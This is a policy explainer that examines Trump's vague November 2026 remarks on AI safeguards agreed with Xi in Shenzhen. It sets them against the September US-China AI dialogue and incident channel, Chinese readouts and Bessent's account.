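# How Trump described the AI safeguards he said he and Xi agreed on in November 2026

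## The Shenzhen meeting and what the two governments had already set up

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, in southern China. In two television interviews and a White House briefing over the following days, Trump said they had agreed on safeguards for artificial intelligence, but he gave few specifics. A safeguard, or guardrail, is any rule or practice meant to prevent harm from AI. Trump uses both words and has not listed what they cover. An understanding between these two governments would be unusually important because their countries lead the world in frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time.

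Trump went to Shenzhen for the annual leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific, which China hosted on 18 and 19 November. He and Xi held their own meeting on the second day, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). They had already met three times since Trump returned to office (in Busan in October 2025, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September), according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

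*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls. The two presidents were therefore discussing AI safety while their governments still disagreed over the hardware that AI runs on. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). If Trump was being consistent, the safeguards he went on to describe were for the two countries alone rather than the start of a worldwide regime.

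Within hours, the word "agree" appeared in a headline from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The article does not define "minimum guardrails".

### What the governments announced in September

By then, the two governments had been holding talks on AI for about two months. China had announced the talks after Trump's visit to Beijing in May. In early September, Chen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the first session was near and that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. According to Chen, these would be the first official US-China talks of Trump's second term devoted only to AI.

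China's commerce ministry said on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade setting helps explain why a finance minister, rather than a science or defence official, has done so much of the talking about AI and China. The first dialogue also explains why both governments, in the announcements that followed, wrote of the "next" exchange in a series they were only just unveiling.

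After that weekend's talks in New York with Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. His reason, according to the Associated Press story *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026), was that "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" should move from opacity towards transparency, as with any cross-border activity. Chinese state media reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI". At that point, the mechanism was publicly only an American proposal.

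Xi's state visit to Washington ran from 23 to 25 September, and by its end the proposal had become a shared announcement. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late that Friday night. Xinhua published China's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the next day. AI was the seventh of the eight items. The American wording below is as Yonhap quoted it.

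| | The White House, 25 September | Xinhua, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
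| What to call the technology | Both sides to say "super intelligence" | No such item |

Apart from the name, the two versions match almost word for word. The one difference of timing is small: China named the month, while the White House set a deadline. What would count as the next exchange is less clear. Yonhap took the phrase to point to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, but the first exchange had been a session between officials, and a second one might be too. (Whether it took place is a matter for a later section.)

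The AI dialogue is the easier of the two arrangements to understand, since its stated purpose is to exchange views. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was quick to set a limit on it. In a post quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

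The incident channel is a line of communication for use when something goes wrong. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. That comparison makes the channel sound more developed than it is. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other, and Stan pointed out that the White House had not defined an incident. A cyberattack carried out by AI agents or a model that escaped its developer's control might qualify, but neither government's wording makes this clear.

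In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). More than six weeks after the two countries announced the channel, he still described it as something they planned to establish. A week later, two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported Bessent's view that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. It also reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but its account is consistent with the September texts, which don't address either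 point.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, their governments had held one session of their dialogue, and the channel was probably still only a plan. Neither one restricts what a company may build or release. The safeguards Trump described afterwards would have been new if they were rules in the ordinary sense, but not if he meant the dialogue and the channel, which were two months old.

In September, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication. It is easy to confuse with the incident channel, but Xinhua listed it separately from the eight items and did not mention AI in describing it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) covered the military work alongside the AI channel and reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from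 escalating.

### Why the White House says "super intelligence"

Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that official US documents would call AI "super intelligence" (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). He said the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake" and called the new term "much more accurate". An executive order the same month required all federal departments and agencies to make the switch. Trump told reporters "It's not AI, it's SI" after a White House gathering of technology executives, according to the critical newsletter What Did Trump Do Today? (2026, *Apparently AI Wasn't Trumpy Enough*).

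AI developers already used the word "superintelligence", usually for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. A government that also uses the word for chatbots risks being misunderstood. Giella found in December that some federal agencies were still writing "AI".

The table above shows that both governments meant AI in general in the September arrangements, because the White House wrote "SI incidents" where China wrote "AI incidents" in an otherwise near-identical sentence. It is sensible to read Trump's November remarks the same way by default, taking a safeguard on "super intelligence" to mean a safeguard on AI, without implying that he and Xi had discussed systems smarter than people. This reading is not certain, because Trump does not always separate the name from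 its older meaning. On 4 December he defended the term by saying that the technology "is indeed super", and added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

### Readouts, fact sheets, joint statements and treaties

The White House listed the new name as something both leaders had accepted. China's list doesn't include it, and the Chinese government's account of the Shenzhen meeting still used "AI". Perhaps Xi agreed out of politeness and his officials ignored it, or perhaps the White House reported a courtesy as an agreement. Either way, it matters who wrote a diplomatic document and who had to approve it.

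A readout is a government's published summary of a meeting. The other side need not endorse it and may not have seen it in advance. The government publishing it chooses what to include and can attribute statements to the other leader, accurately or not. After the Oval Office talks of 24 September, China's foreign ministry published a readout according to which Trump said that the two countries "should maintain dialogue and strengthen cooperation on AI". The White House had published no readout by the next morning (Stan, 2026, *'Always under human control'*), so during that time Beijing's was the only available account of what Trump had told Xi about AI in private.

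A fact sheet also comes from one government, but it lists results instead of summarizing a conversation, and the U.S. government also uses it as publicity. When the two countries agreed in Geneva in May 2025 to cut tariffs, the White House titled its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025), wording that Chinese negotiators would not have accepted.

That fact sheet also mentions a joint statement on trade, which the White House called the first with China in many years. A joint statement is a single text that both governments negotiate and publish, so neither can later say that the other misreported it, though each may interpret a vague phrase differently. Most joint statements are political commitments, which a government can abandon without breaking international law. The two countries have found it hard to agree on even a joint statement about AI. According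 to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, an earlier round of talks, before Trump's second term, ended without one, and the Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" while the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive".

In September, the two governments published separate documents a day apart that described the AI dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words. They could hardly have done so without settling the text together, so on these two points the documents come close to a joint statement. Although the arrangements are thin, they are good evidence that the governments really did agree to hold talks and set up a channel.

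A treaty goes further because it is a written agreement that binds states under international law, so a state that breaks it commits a legal wrong rather than just changing its policy. An American president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present to make a treaty, although presidents also make binding executive agreements without asking the Senate. Nothing the two governments announced on AI in September was presented as binding. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis*, as the state visit closed, that it had ended without a formal AI agreement. The fact sheet came out a few hours later and added a dialogue and a planned channel, but it set no terms for either side beyond setting them up.

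## What Trump said in the three appearances

Trump spoke about AI rules and Xi on Fox News on 19 November, and then on NBC and at a White House briefing over the next few days. The Fox remarks are the best documented, but mostly through news agencies' paraphrases.

### One Fox interview or two

Trump gave Fox News a live interview from Shenzhen during the summit. Fox reporter Jacqui Heinrich was with him, and Laura Ingraham, who hosts *The Ingraham Angle*, joined from the United States. The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a release promoting the interview, was published on 19 November and said it took place "last night". Roll Call's *Jacqui Heinrich and Laura Ingraham of Fox News Interview Donald Trump Live* (2026) dated it 19 November. Both are right, because Shenzhen is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so the evening of 18 November in Washington was the morning of 19 November in Shenzhen.

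This interview came before Trump's formal talks with Xi. *Fox Host Interrupts Live Trump Interview Before Big Meeting* (Vaillancourt, 2026) reports that as Heinrich was wrapping up, Ingraham cut in to ask Trump, "before he goes on to meet with Xi and Putin", why it was an advantage to meet both men at once. Russian President Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, for three-way talks on nuclear weapons. Trump spoke for another eight minutes, blaming Barack Obama for driving Russia and China together over energy, and then left for a group photograph with the other leaders.

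AI came up at some point, since the White House put "Super Intelligence" in the title of its release. But the talks had not yet happened, so Trump could not have been describing their outcome.

Trump probably made his remarks about rules in a second Fox interview, after the talks. The main evidence is *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels* (Nieuws.nl, 2026), a story from the Dutch news agency ANP. In it, Trump also says that he and Xi did not discuss the American chipmaker Nvidia at length when they met in Shenzhen, so he was speaking after a meeting. The timing also supports this. *Trump to meet Xi in Shenzhen ahead of high-stakes trilateral talks* (Mion, Price and colleagues, 2026) placed the Xi meeting before the three-way summit, and *Trump's historic summit with Xi, Putin marks diplomatic milestone* (DiMella, 2026) reported that summit as under way or finished by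 early evening in Shenzhen. The ANP story appeared the following morning, Shenzhen time.

| Published | Washington time | Shenzhen time |
|---|---|---|
| Vaillancourt on the live interview | 18 November, 9:33 p.m. | 19 November, 10:33 a.m. |
| DiMella on the three-way summit | 19 November, 5:17 a.m. | 19 November, 6:17 p.m. |
| The White House on the live interview | 19 November, 2:20 p.m. | 20 November, 3:20 a.m. |
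| Nieuws.nl on the remarks about rules | 19 November, 7:12 p.m. | 20 November, 8:12 a.m. |

The first and last of these are more than 21 hours apart. News agencies rarely wait that long to report what a president said on live television. A recorded interview that Fox broadcast on the evening of 19 November would explain the gap. Fox did the same in May, when Bret Baier interviewed Trump in Beijing on a Friday morning and the network aired the conversation at 6 p.m. Eastern, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026).

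Some doubt remains. Vaillancourt wrote that Trump had met Xi and Putin the day before the live interview, so Trump might have had an earlier conversation in mind. Trump also took a question about Nvidia in the live interview, but it concerned allegations about the company's former chief executive, not what Xi had said.

### "Reasonable" or "moderate" rules

According to ANP, Trump told Fox that he and Xi both favoured AI regulation aimed at safety and planned to work together on it. This describes a shared intention, with the rules still to be written. ANP did not name the interviewer, give the question or report any example of a rule.

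Trump more likely called the rules "reasonable" than "moderate" on Fox. The Dutch story's headline calls them *gematigde* ("moderate"), but its text puts *redelijke regels* ("reasonable rules") in quotation marks. The text is the better guide to what he said, since headline writers often paraphrase. News Made Clear's English-language *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), which credits Reuters, also reported that both leaders backed safety regulations and would work on reasonable rules. This is weak support, because News Made Clear is a partly automated Dutch site summarizing another outlet's story and it does not present the phrase as a direct quotation.

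Around the same time, Trump was asked about working with Democrats on AI regulation. He said he would not veto safeguards if they were "reasonable", but he objected to measures that he thought would destroy trillions of dollars in value. News Made Clear took this from the financial news service Newsquawk and did not say where Trump was speaking. The remark was about American law, so it is not evidence of what he told Xi.

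Trump also rejected global AI regulation in his APEC speech, before he met Xi on 19 November. But he said in the same speech that the technology's harmful aspects needed careful management, according to News Made Clear.

### NBC and the White House briefing

The two later appearances are much less well documented. Trump spoke of safeguards "at least on a minimal basis", most likely in the NBC interview. He also spoke of joint safety measures whose details had not been worked out, most likely at the White House briefing. Both attributions are tentative, and the second remark is paraphrased here, as its exact wording is uncertain.

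It is also unclear what the NBC interviewer asked, or whether Trump declined to give an example, which makes a phrase as short as "at least on a minimal basis" hard to interpret. He may have volunteered it as a description of what he and Xi had discussed, or he may have retreated to a smaller claim under questioning. The idea of a minimum had already appeared on the day of the summit, in the BigGo Finance headline about "minimum guardrails".

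The briefing took place on 20 or 21 November. The time difference may explain the two dates, because any event after 11 a.m. in Washington falls on the next day in China. In Washington the date was probably Friday the 20th, since White House briefings are unusual on Saturdays. If Trump did say at the briefing that the details were not worked out, that is the most important qualification in the three appearances, because it came from him rather than from a sceptical reporter.

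| Date | Outlet or setting | Key words | What was left unspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Fox News, probably a second interview after the talks with Xi | "Reasonable rules" in the reports; "moderate" in a Dutch headline | What the rules would require, and of whom |
| Uncertain, within days of the summit | NBC interview | "At least on a minimal basis" (probable attribution) | Which safeguards would make up the minimum |
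| Probably 20 November | White House briefing | Joint safety measures, details not worked out (paraphrase, probable attribution) | The measures themselves, and any timetable |

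## What "moderate" and "minimal" safeguards can mean

According to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish newspaper story that relies on Reuters, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought having guardrails, "at least on a minimal basis", was positive. When the interviewer asked what a minimal level was, he replied that they had not gone into definitions.

The story appeared at 11:22 a.m. Washington time on 19 November, so the NBC remark was public several hours before the first reports of "reasonable rules" on Fox. Trump's reply also limits what we can infer from these words. If the two presidents did not discuss definitions, there is no agreed minimum to be revealed later, and the phrases are better evidence of Trump's attitude to rules than of the content of any rule. The readings below are interpretations that Trump has not endorsed.

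### Moderate compared with what?

Safeguards are moderate only in comparison with something else, and Trump did not say what. He could have been comparing them with no rules, current US rules or rules that others propose.

On Fox, Trump more likely used the word "reasonable", which suggests that a rule's benefits justify its burdens. A strict rule can be reasonable without being moderate if the danger is great enough. The Dutch headline therefore makes Trump sound more committed to light rules than "reasonable" does.

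If "moderate" is measured against having no rules, even a small obligation could go beyond it. Moderate safeguards would then require very little, perhaps a duty to tell the government that a new model is coming. This reading would suit Trump's usual preference, which Nieuws.nl described as having as few AI rules as possible.

Current US rules are a slightly higher starting point. Shivaram (2026) reported for NPR that Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI safeguards within days of taking office, and that he later opposed state AI laws because a "patchwork" of rules would be too complicated. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 he and a group of AI company leaders signed an accord under which the industry would "self-police", with internal and external reviews of the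 technology. A moderate next step might be making those reviews compulsory. But Trump may think the accord is already moderate, in which case "moderate" safeguards would add nothing new.

"Moderate" can cover the widest range of safeguards when they are compared with the rules others have proposed. In Congress, Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, described several bipartisan bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain a way to shut them down, and would let three senior officials step in if a system was causing harm. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking AI agents and revoking their access. Outside Congress, some campaigners want to halt frontier training altogether, and almost any rule is moderate compared with that.

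This last comparison is probably closest to what Trump had in mind. In September he accepted that AI needed some regulation, gave no specifics, and blamed "negative forces" for the warnings that the technology was moving too fast, according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He was opposing people who want strict limits, so "moderate" would then mean less than they want, though how much less is unclear.

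### A floor or a ceiling

"At least" can set a minimum, as when a building code requires at least two exits but lets a builder add a third. It can also mean that the speaker is settling for something small because more seems unlikely or unwelcome, as in "we could at least have a coffee".

"Minimal" could be a floor, meaning Trump thinks the two countries should have at least minimal safeguards and may later want more, or a ceiling, meaning he accepts safeguards only if they stay minimal. If Chinese officials proposed something more ambitious in the next round of talks, American officials could consider it under the first reading but would turn it down under the second.

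Taken literally, "at least" suggests a floor, since it sets no upper limit. Trump's statement on Fox that he and Xi planned to work together on rules also supports this reading, because it suggests that he expected more to follow. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", though without any specific mechanism. Shivaram reported that Trump had said on Fox in the spring that "there should be regulations on AI", after the AI company Anthropic raised the alarm about its own Mythos model.

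The case for a ceiling comes mostly from the other things Trump said that autumn:

- On 14 September he was calling efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and presenting himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI, according to Newsday's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).
- On 24 September, before his talks with Xi in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).
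- On 19 November, the day of the NBC remark, he told the APEC leaders that the United States would not allow anything that stifled AI.

His phrasing in the NBC remark points the same way. He put "you know, at least on a minimal basis" in the middle of a sentence that would otherwise have endorsed guardrails in general. People usually add a phrase like that to soften a statement.

The phrase more likely describes a ceiling on the safeguards Trump would accept than a floor, because that reading fits more of his statements. But he ruled nothing out, which fits the floor reading better. Quoting the phrase as a promise of stronger safeguards later, or as a refusal of them, reads too much into it.

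### Domestic, bilateral and global rules

Rules described as "moderate" or "minimal" can be made by different people. Congress passes US laws, which bind companies operating in the United States, and Xi has no say in them. A bilateral arrangement is between the American and Chinese governments. Global regulation would cover many countries, perhaps through a treaty or an international body.

These kinds can overlap. If Trump and Xi agreed that companies must do something, each government would still have to impose that duty at home, which in the United States might take an act of Congress. An agreement that only commits the two governments to talk or to warn each other doesn't need that step.

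| Trump's statement | Kind of rule | His position |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails "at least on a minimal basis" (NBC) | Bilateral, by context | In favour |
| "Reasonable rules" with Xi (Fox) | Bilateral | In favour |
| No veto of "reasonable" safeguards | Domestic | Would tolerate them |
| "Globalist regulation" (APEC speech) | Global | Against |

#### The remark about a veto

Giella reported that Trump had threatened before the midterm elections to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, and that Democrats then won both chambers. His remark that he would not veto reasonable safeguards is an exception to that threat. It is still a fairly weak commitment, because he can decline to veto a bill without supporting it. While Congress is in session, a bill he neither signs nor vetoes becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays.

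The place and exact time of the remark are uncertain. News Made Clear published it at 7:39 p.m. Washington time on 19 November, too early for it to have come from the White House briefing. Since the question was about working with Democrats, the remark probably came after the elections on 3 November. Newsquawk sends traders headlines as news happens, so 19 November is the most likely date. The second Fox interview is the most likely source, since News Made Clear reported it in the same story, but the remark could also have come from NBC.

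Trump objected to measures that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. This is the only hint of how he would judge a rule, and it suggests he would look at the rule's economic cost. He did not say how he would estimate that cost, or whether he would weigh it against the damage a safeguard might prevent, which could also be large in an AI disaster.

#### The APEC speech

Trump spoke to the APEC leaders on the morning of 19 November, with Xi chairing. He called AI "almost completely good" but warned that it also had harmful aspects, which called for great care, according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on notes from the White House press pool. He did not say who should manage them. He could equally have meant governments or the companies that had just promised to police themselves.

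News outlets disagree about what Trump said he opposed. The press pool heard "any form of robust regulation", but AFP's report, Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) and Europa Press' *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (2026) all have "globalist regulation". "Robust" and "globalist" sound similar enough for a reporter taking quick notes to confuse them. "Globalist" is more likely, because three news agencies have it.

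Whether the word is "globalist" or "robust" changes the meaning a good deal. Someone who opposes "globalist" regulation objects to rules from international bodies but may accept a deal between two countries, whereas opposing "robust" regulation means objecting to any strong rule, including one passed by Congress. In both versions Trump went on to reject "anything to control and stifle SI", which isn't limited to international rules.

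He also had a commercial reason to reject common rules in front of that audience. The United States is promoting its AI in the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei through an export programme (楊, 2026, *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」*). Shared regional rules would be more likely to hinder those sales than a safety arrangement with China alone.

### Do the statements contradict one another?

Within a day, Trump rejected AI regulation in front of the APEC leaders and told American television that he and Xi wanted some. The argument that he contradicted himself goes like this:

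1. At APEC, Trump said that the United States opposed globalist regulation of AI, along with anything that would control and stifle it.
2. Safeguards agreed with China would be international regulation of AI, and they would control it to some degree.
3. After meeting Xi, Trump said that they both favoured safety regulation and would work together on reasonable rules.
4. He therefore supports something that he had just said the United States would not allow.

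Premises 1 and 3 are reports of what he said, although the wording of the first is disputed. Premise 2 is the weak one.

The obvious reply is that an agreement between two countries is not global governance. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own nuclear missiles by treaty without setting rules for anyone else. More recently, the AI incident channel that CBS News reported in September was an arrangement with China alone, and Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned against global governance at about the same time. The administration was therefore already treating bilateral arrangements and global governance as separate before Shenzhen.

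This reply addresses "globalist" but not "control and stifle". A safeguard that required anything of a company would control AI in some sense, whoever agreed to it. Trump can avoid the contradiction only if by "control and stifle" he meant control strict enough to stifle AI. That is a natural reading, and it fits his call for careful management a moment earlier, but it allows only light safeguards. If he said "robust", the same limit follows even more directly.

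His earlier remarks about China make it harder to accept the reply as a full account of his views. On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the AI dialogue, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. He was objecting to a bilateral arrangement, so his opposition can't have been limited to global ones. Either he had changed his mind by November, or he considers "reasonable rules" something less than governing the technology.

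Relying on the number of countries is also misleading because a strong rule that bound both American and Chinese companies would shape the AI that people use almost everywhere. If Trump dislikes global rules because foreigners would write them, a deal with Xi avoids part of the problem, since Trump would have to approve it. If he dislikes them because they would cost American companies money, a deal with Xi could be just as bad as a global one.

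The November statements are therefore consistent if the safeguards are both bilateral and light. A strong bilateral safeguard would bring the contradiction back.

### Two hypothetical rules

Two hypothetical rules can help test these readings. Under the first, every developer would have to submit each frontier model to its own government for testing before release. Under the second, the two governments would agree to cap training compute, the number of calculations a company in either country could use to train a model. Trump has not publicly linked either rule to his talks with Xi. The answers below are judgements about whether each rule would fit each reading.

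| Reading | Mandatory testing before release | Agreed cap on training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate compared with no rules | Probably not | No |
| Moderate compared with current US rules | Possibly | No |
| Moderate compared with what others propose | Yes | Only next to a complete halt |
| Minimal as a floor | Allowed but not promised | Allowed but not promised |
| Minimal as a ceiling | Probably not | No, unless set too high to matter |
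| Domestic law that Trump would not veto | Possibly, if it is cheap | Almost certainly not |
| Light bilateral arrangement | Possibly, if each side tests its own models | No, unless set too high to matter |
| Global regulation, which he rejects | No | No |

Mandatory testing is harder to judge. In its favour, the companies already agreed to external reviews of their models in their September accord. But Trump revoked a Biden order that only required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their own safety tests with the government, and compulsory government testing would go further than that.

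Whether a testing rule seems moderate depends a lot on what officials can do when a model fails. If they can only warn the company, the main effect is some delay, and Trump could plausibly call the rule reasonable. If they can block the release, one decision could deprive a company of its most valuable product, and he could easily raise his objection about trillions of dollars. Testing "every frontier model" is also a demanding requirement. A test for only a few dangerous abilities, such as hacking, would be more likely to count as minimal.

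A compute cap is much harder to describe as moderate or minimal. It would restrict a company because of the size of its training run, even if the resulting model was harmless. A cap far above anything companies planned would restrict no one at first and might even count as minimal, but it would begin to limit companies as training runs grew. A cap near today's level would stop that growth at once, and it is hard to think of a clearer way to "control and stifle" AI.

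The effect of a cap would also depend on whether Trump meant a domestic rule or one agreed with China. If the United States capped only its own companies, Chinese developers could carry on, and Trump said in September that he did not want to give up the American lead. An agreed cap would in principle avoid this problem because it would bind both sides, but each government would need a way to check the other's data centres. An equal limit would also hold back whichever country had more computing power, and American export controls on chips are meant to ensure that the United States has more.

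Only the floor reading allows both rules, because it doesn't rule anything out. The ceiling reading can be tested. If American officials offered China compulsory testing with the power to delay a release, it would be hard to keep believing that Trump meant "minimal" as a limit.

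## Whether the safeguards were agreed

Two leaders can be said to have agreed about AI if they both think guardrails are good or if they each promise to test their models before release, but only the promise commits them to do anything.

### From a shared opinion to a treaty

| Step | What the two sides have | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opinion | The same view of a problem | Nothing, since neither side has promised anything |
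| Agreement in principle | A common aim, with terms still to come | Refusing to negotiate |
| Oral understanding | Terms that the leaders have spoken but not published | Acting against the terms, if both sides remember them the same way |
| Published joint text | Wording that both governments have approved | Acting against the wording in public view |
| Binding treaty | Written obligations under international law | Acting against the wording, which is then a legal wrong |

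The steps run roughly from weak to strong, but a spoken promise can be more binding than its place in the table suggests. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Claus Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland. Norway later disputed the claim, and in 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Ihlen's assurance was binding. He had given it in response to a definite request and recorded it in a minute of the conversation.

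A published text can also be weaker than it looks. Trump, Xi and Putin released a joint declaration after their three-way summit on 19 November. It has only four points, according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The White House also posted it, under the title *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) called it symbolic. The declaration commits the three powers to a dialogue on nuclear risks, but sets no time frame and requires no cuts in their arsenals.

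The declaration does not mention AI. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists common understandings on four subjects, UN reform, energy security, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risk, but none on AI. Russia's presence may explain this, because Trump was describing something between himself and Xi. Still, American and Chinese officials agreed on joint wording in Shenzhen that day on subjects where their presidents wanted it.

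### How far Trump's own statements go

Trump described a shared opinion when he told NBC that he and Xi both thought guardrails were positive. He went further on Fox, saying they would work together on rules. That is an agreement in principle, provided that Xi would describe the aim in the same way. Trump later admitted that the details were not worked out, which closely fits an agreement that is only in principle.

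Trump told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. That answer is better documented, and it rules out anything stronger, because an oral understanding needs terms. If the two sides promise to keep "minimal" guardrails without defining the minimum, each side can decide that it already complies.

BigGo Finance's report of agreed "minimum guardrails" has the same gap. The only support in its summary is Trump's remark that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and shared a strong interest in it, which doesn't show that they agreed on any safeguards.

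### The Chinese readout of 19 November

*习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), by the Xinhua reporters 杨 and 王 (2026), is the fullest Chinese account. It is short and consists mostly of Xi's remarks. He says the relationship is stable and improving, the two presidents' teams need to keep up with them, and the two countries should lengthen their list of joint projects and shorten their list of problems. He warns Trump about Taiwan, asks for more communication on trade, and praises joint work on drugs, deportations and telephone fraud. Last, he says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI, guard against its security risks, and ensure that it always remains under human control.

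Trump's part is shorter still. He thanks his hosts, says that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, and asks for more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence", in Xinhua's English wording. Listed with farm products and energy, super intelligence sounds more like an export than a danger. Trump does not respond to Xi's point about human control anywhere in the text.

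The readout contains no agreement on AI. It uses the word "agreed" only in a separate paragraph about "both sides", which comes after the two men's remarks. That paragraph says both sides considered the meeting positive and constructive and agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The sentence about AI is attributed to Xi alone and uses "should". At most, the action plan could lead to an agreement on AI indirectly, because it is supposed to carry out what the two presidents have already settled, and that could include the AI dialogue and incident channel from September.

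Xi had also made the same points to Trump in Washington on 24 September, saying that people must keep control of AI technology and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse, according to Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026) ("Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump"). The November sentence is therefore good evidence of Xi's position, but it does little to show that anything new happened in Shenzhen.

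There are two reasons not to make too much of what the readout leaves out. One is that Chinese editors cut things. The English version on the Chinese government's own website, also by Xinhua, omits Trump's request for cooperation on super intelligence, which the other versions include. If one official text can drop a remark that another official text reports, then all of them may have dropped something else. (The same version also has "safety risks" where the other English text has "security risks". The Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both, so it would be a mistake to find a hint of military matters in "security".)

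The other reason is that the readout of 24 September also left out an agreement on AI. In it, Xi said only that the two sides could continue their dialogue, but two days later Xinhua listed the dialogue and the incident channel among the results of the visit. No such list seems to have followed the Shenzhen meeting, however.

### Bessent's account

Bessent was much more specific than Trump. After returning from Shenzhen, he told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Reuters also reported that the agreement included "other safeguards", but did not name any.

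| | Trump | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI safety in general | Military decisions | AI risks in general |
| What people must do | Not specified | Be "involved" | Keep AI under "human control" |
| Military use of AI | Absent from his reported remarks | The main point | Absent |
| Status | Both leaders in favour, details not worked out | "Agreed" | Xi thinks that the two countries "should" |

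Bessent is a better source on this military question than a Treasury secretary would normally be, because he leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He also told CNBC that spying allegations involving Nvidia's former chief executive had not come up between the two presidents, so he was either in the room or had spoken to someone who was.

He also had a reason to make the conversation sound productive. He called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, which Renshaw and Hunnicutt had found "produced few tangible victories". With the trade announcements delayed, a shared view about killer robots was an attractive result to report. This doesn't make his claim false, but it is a reason to want a second source, most obviously Trump.

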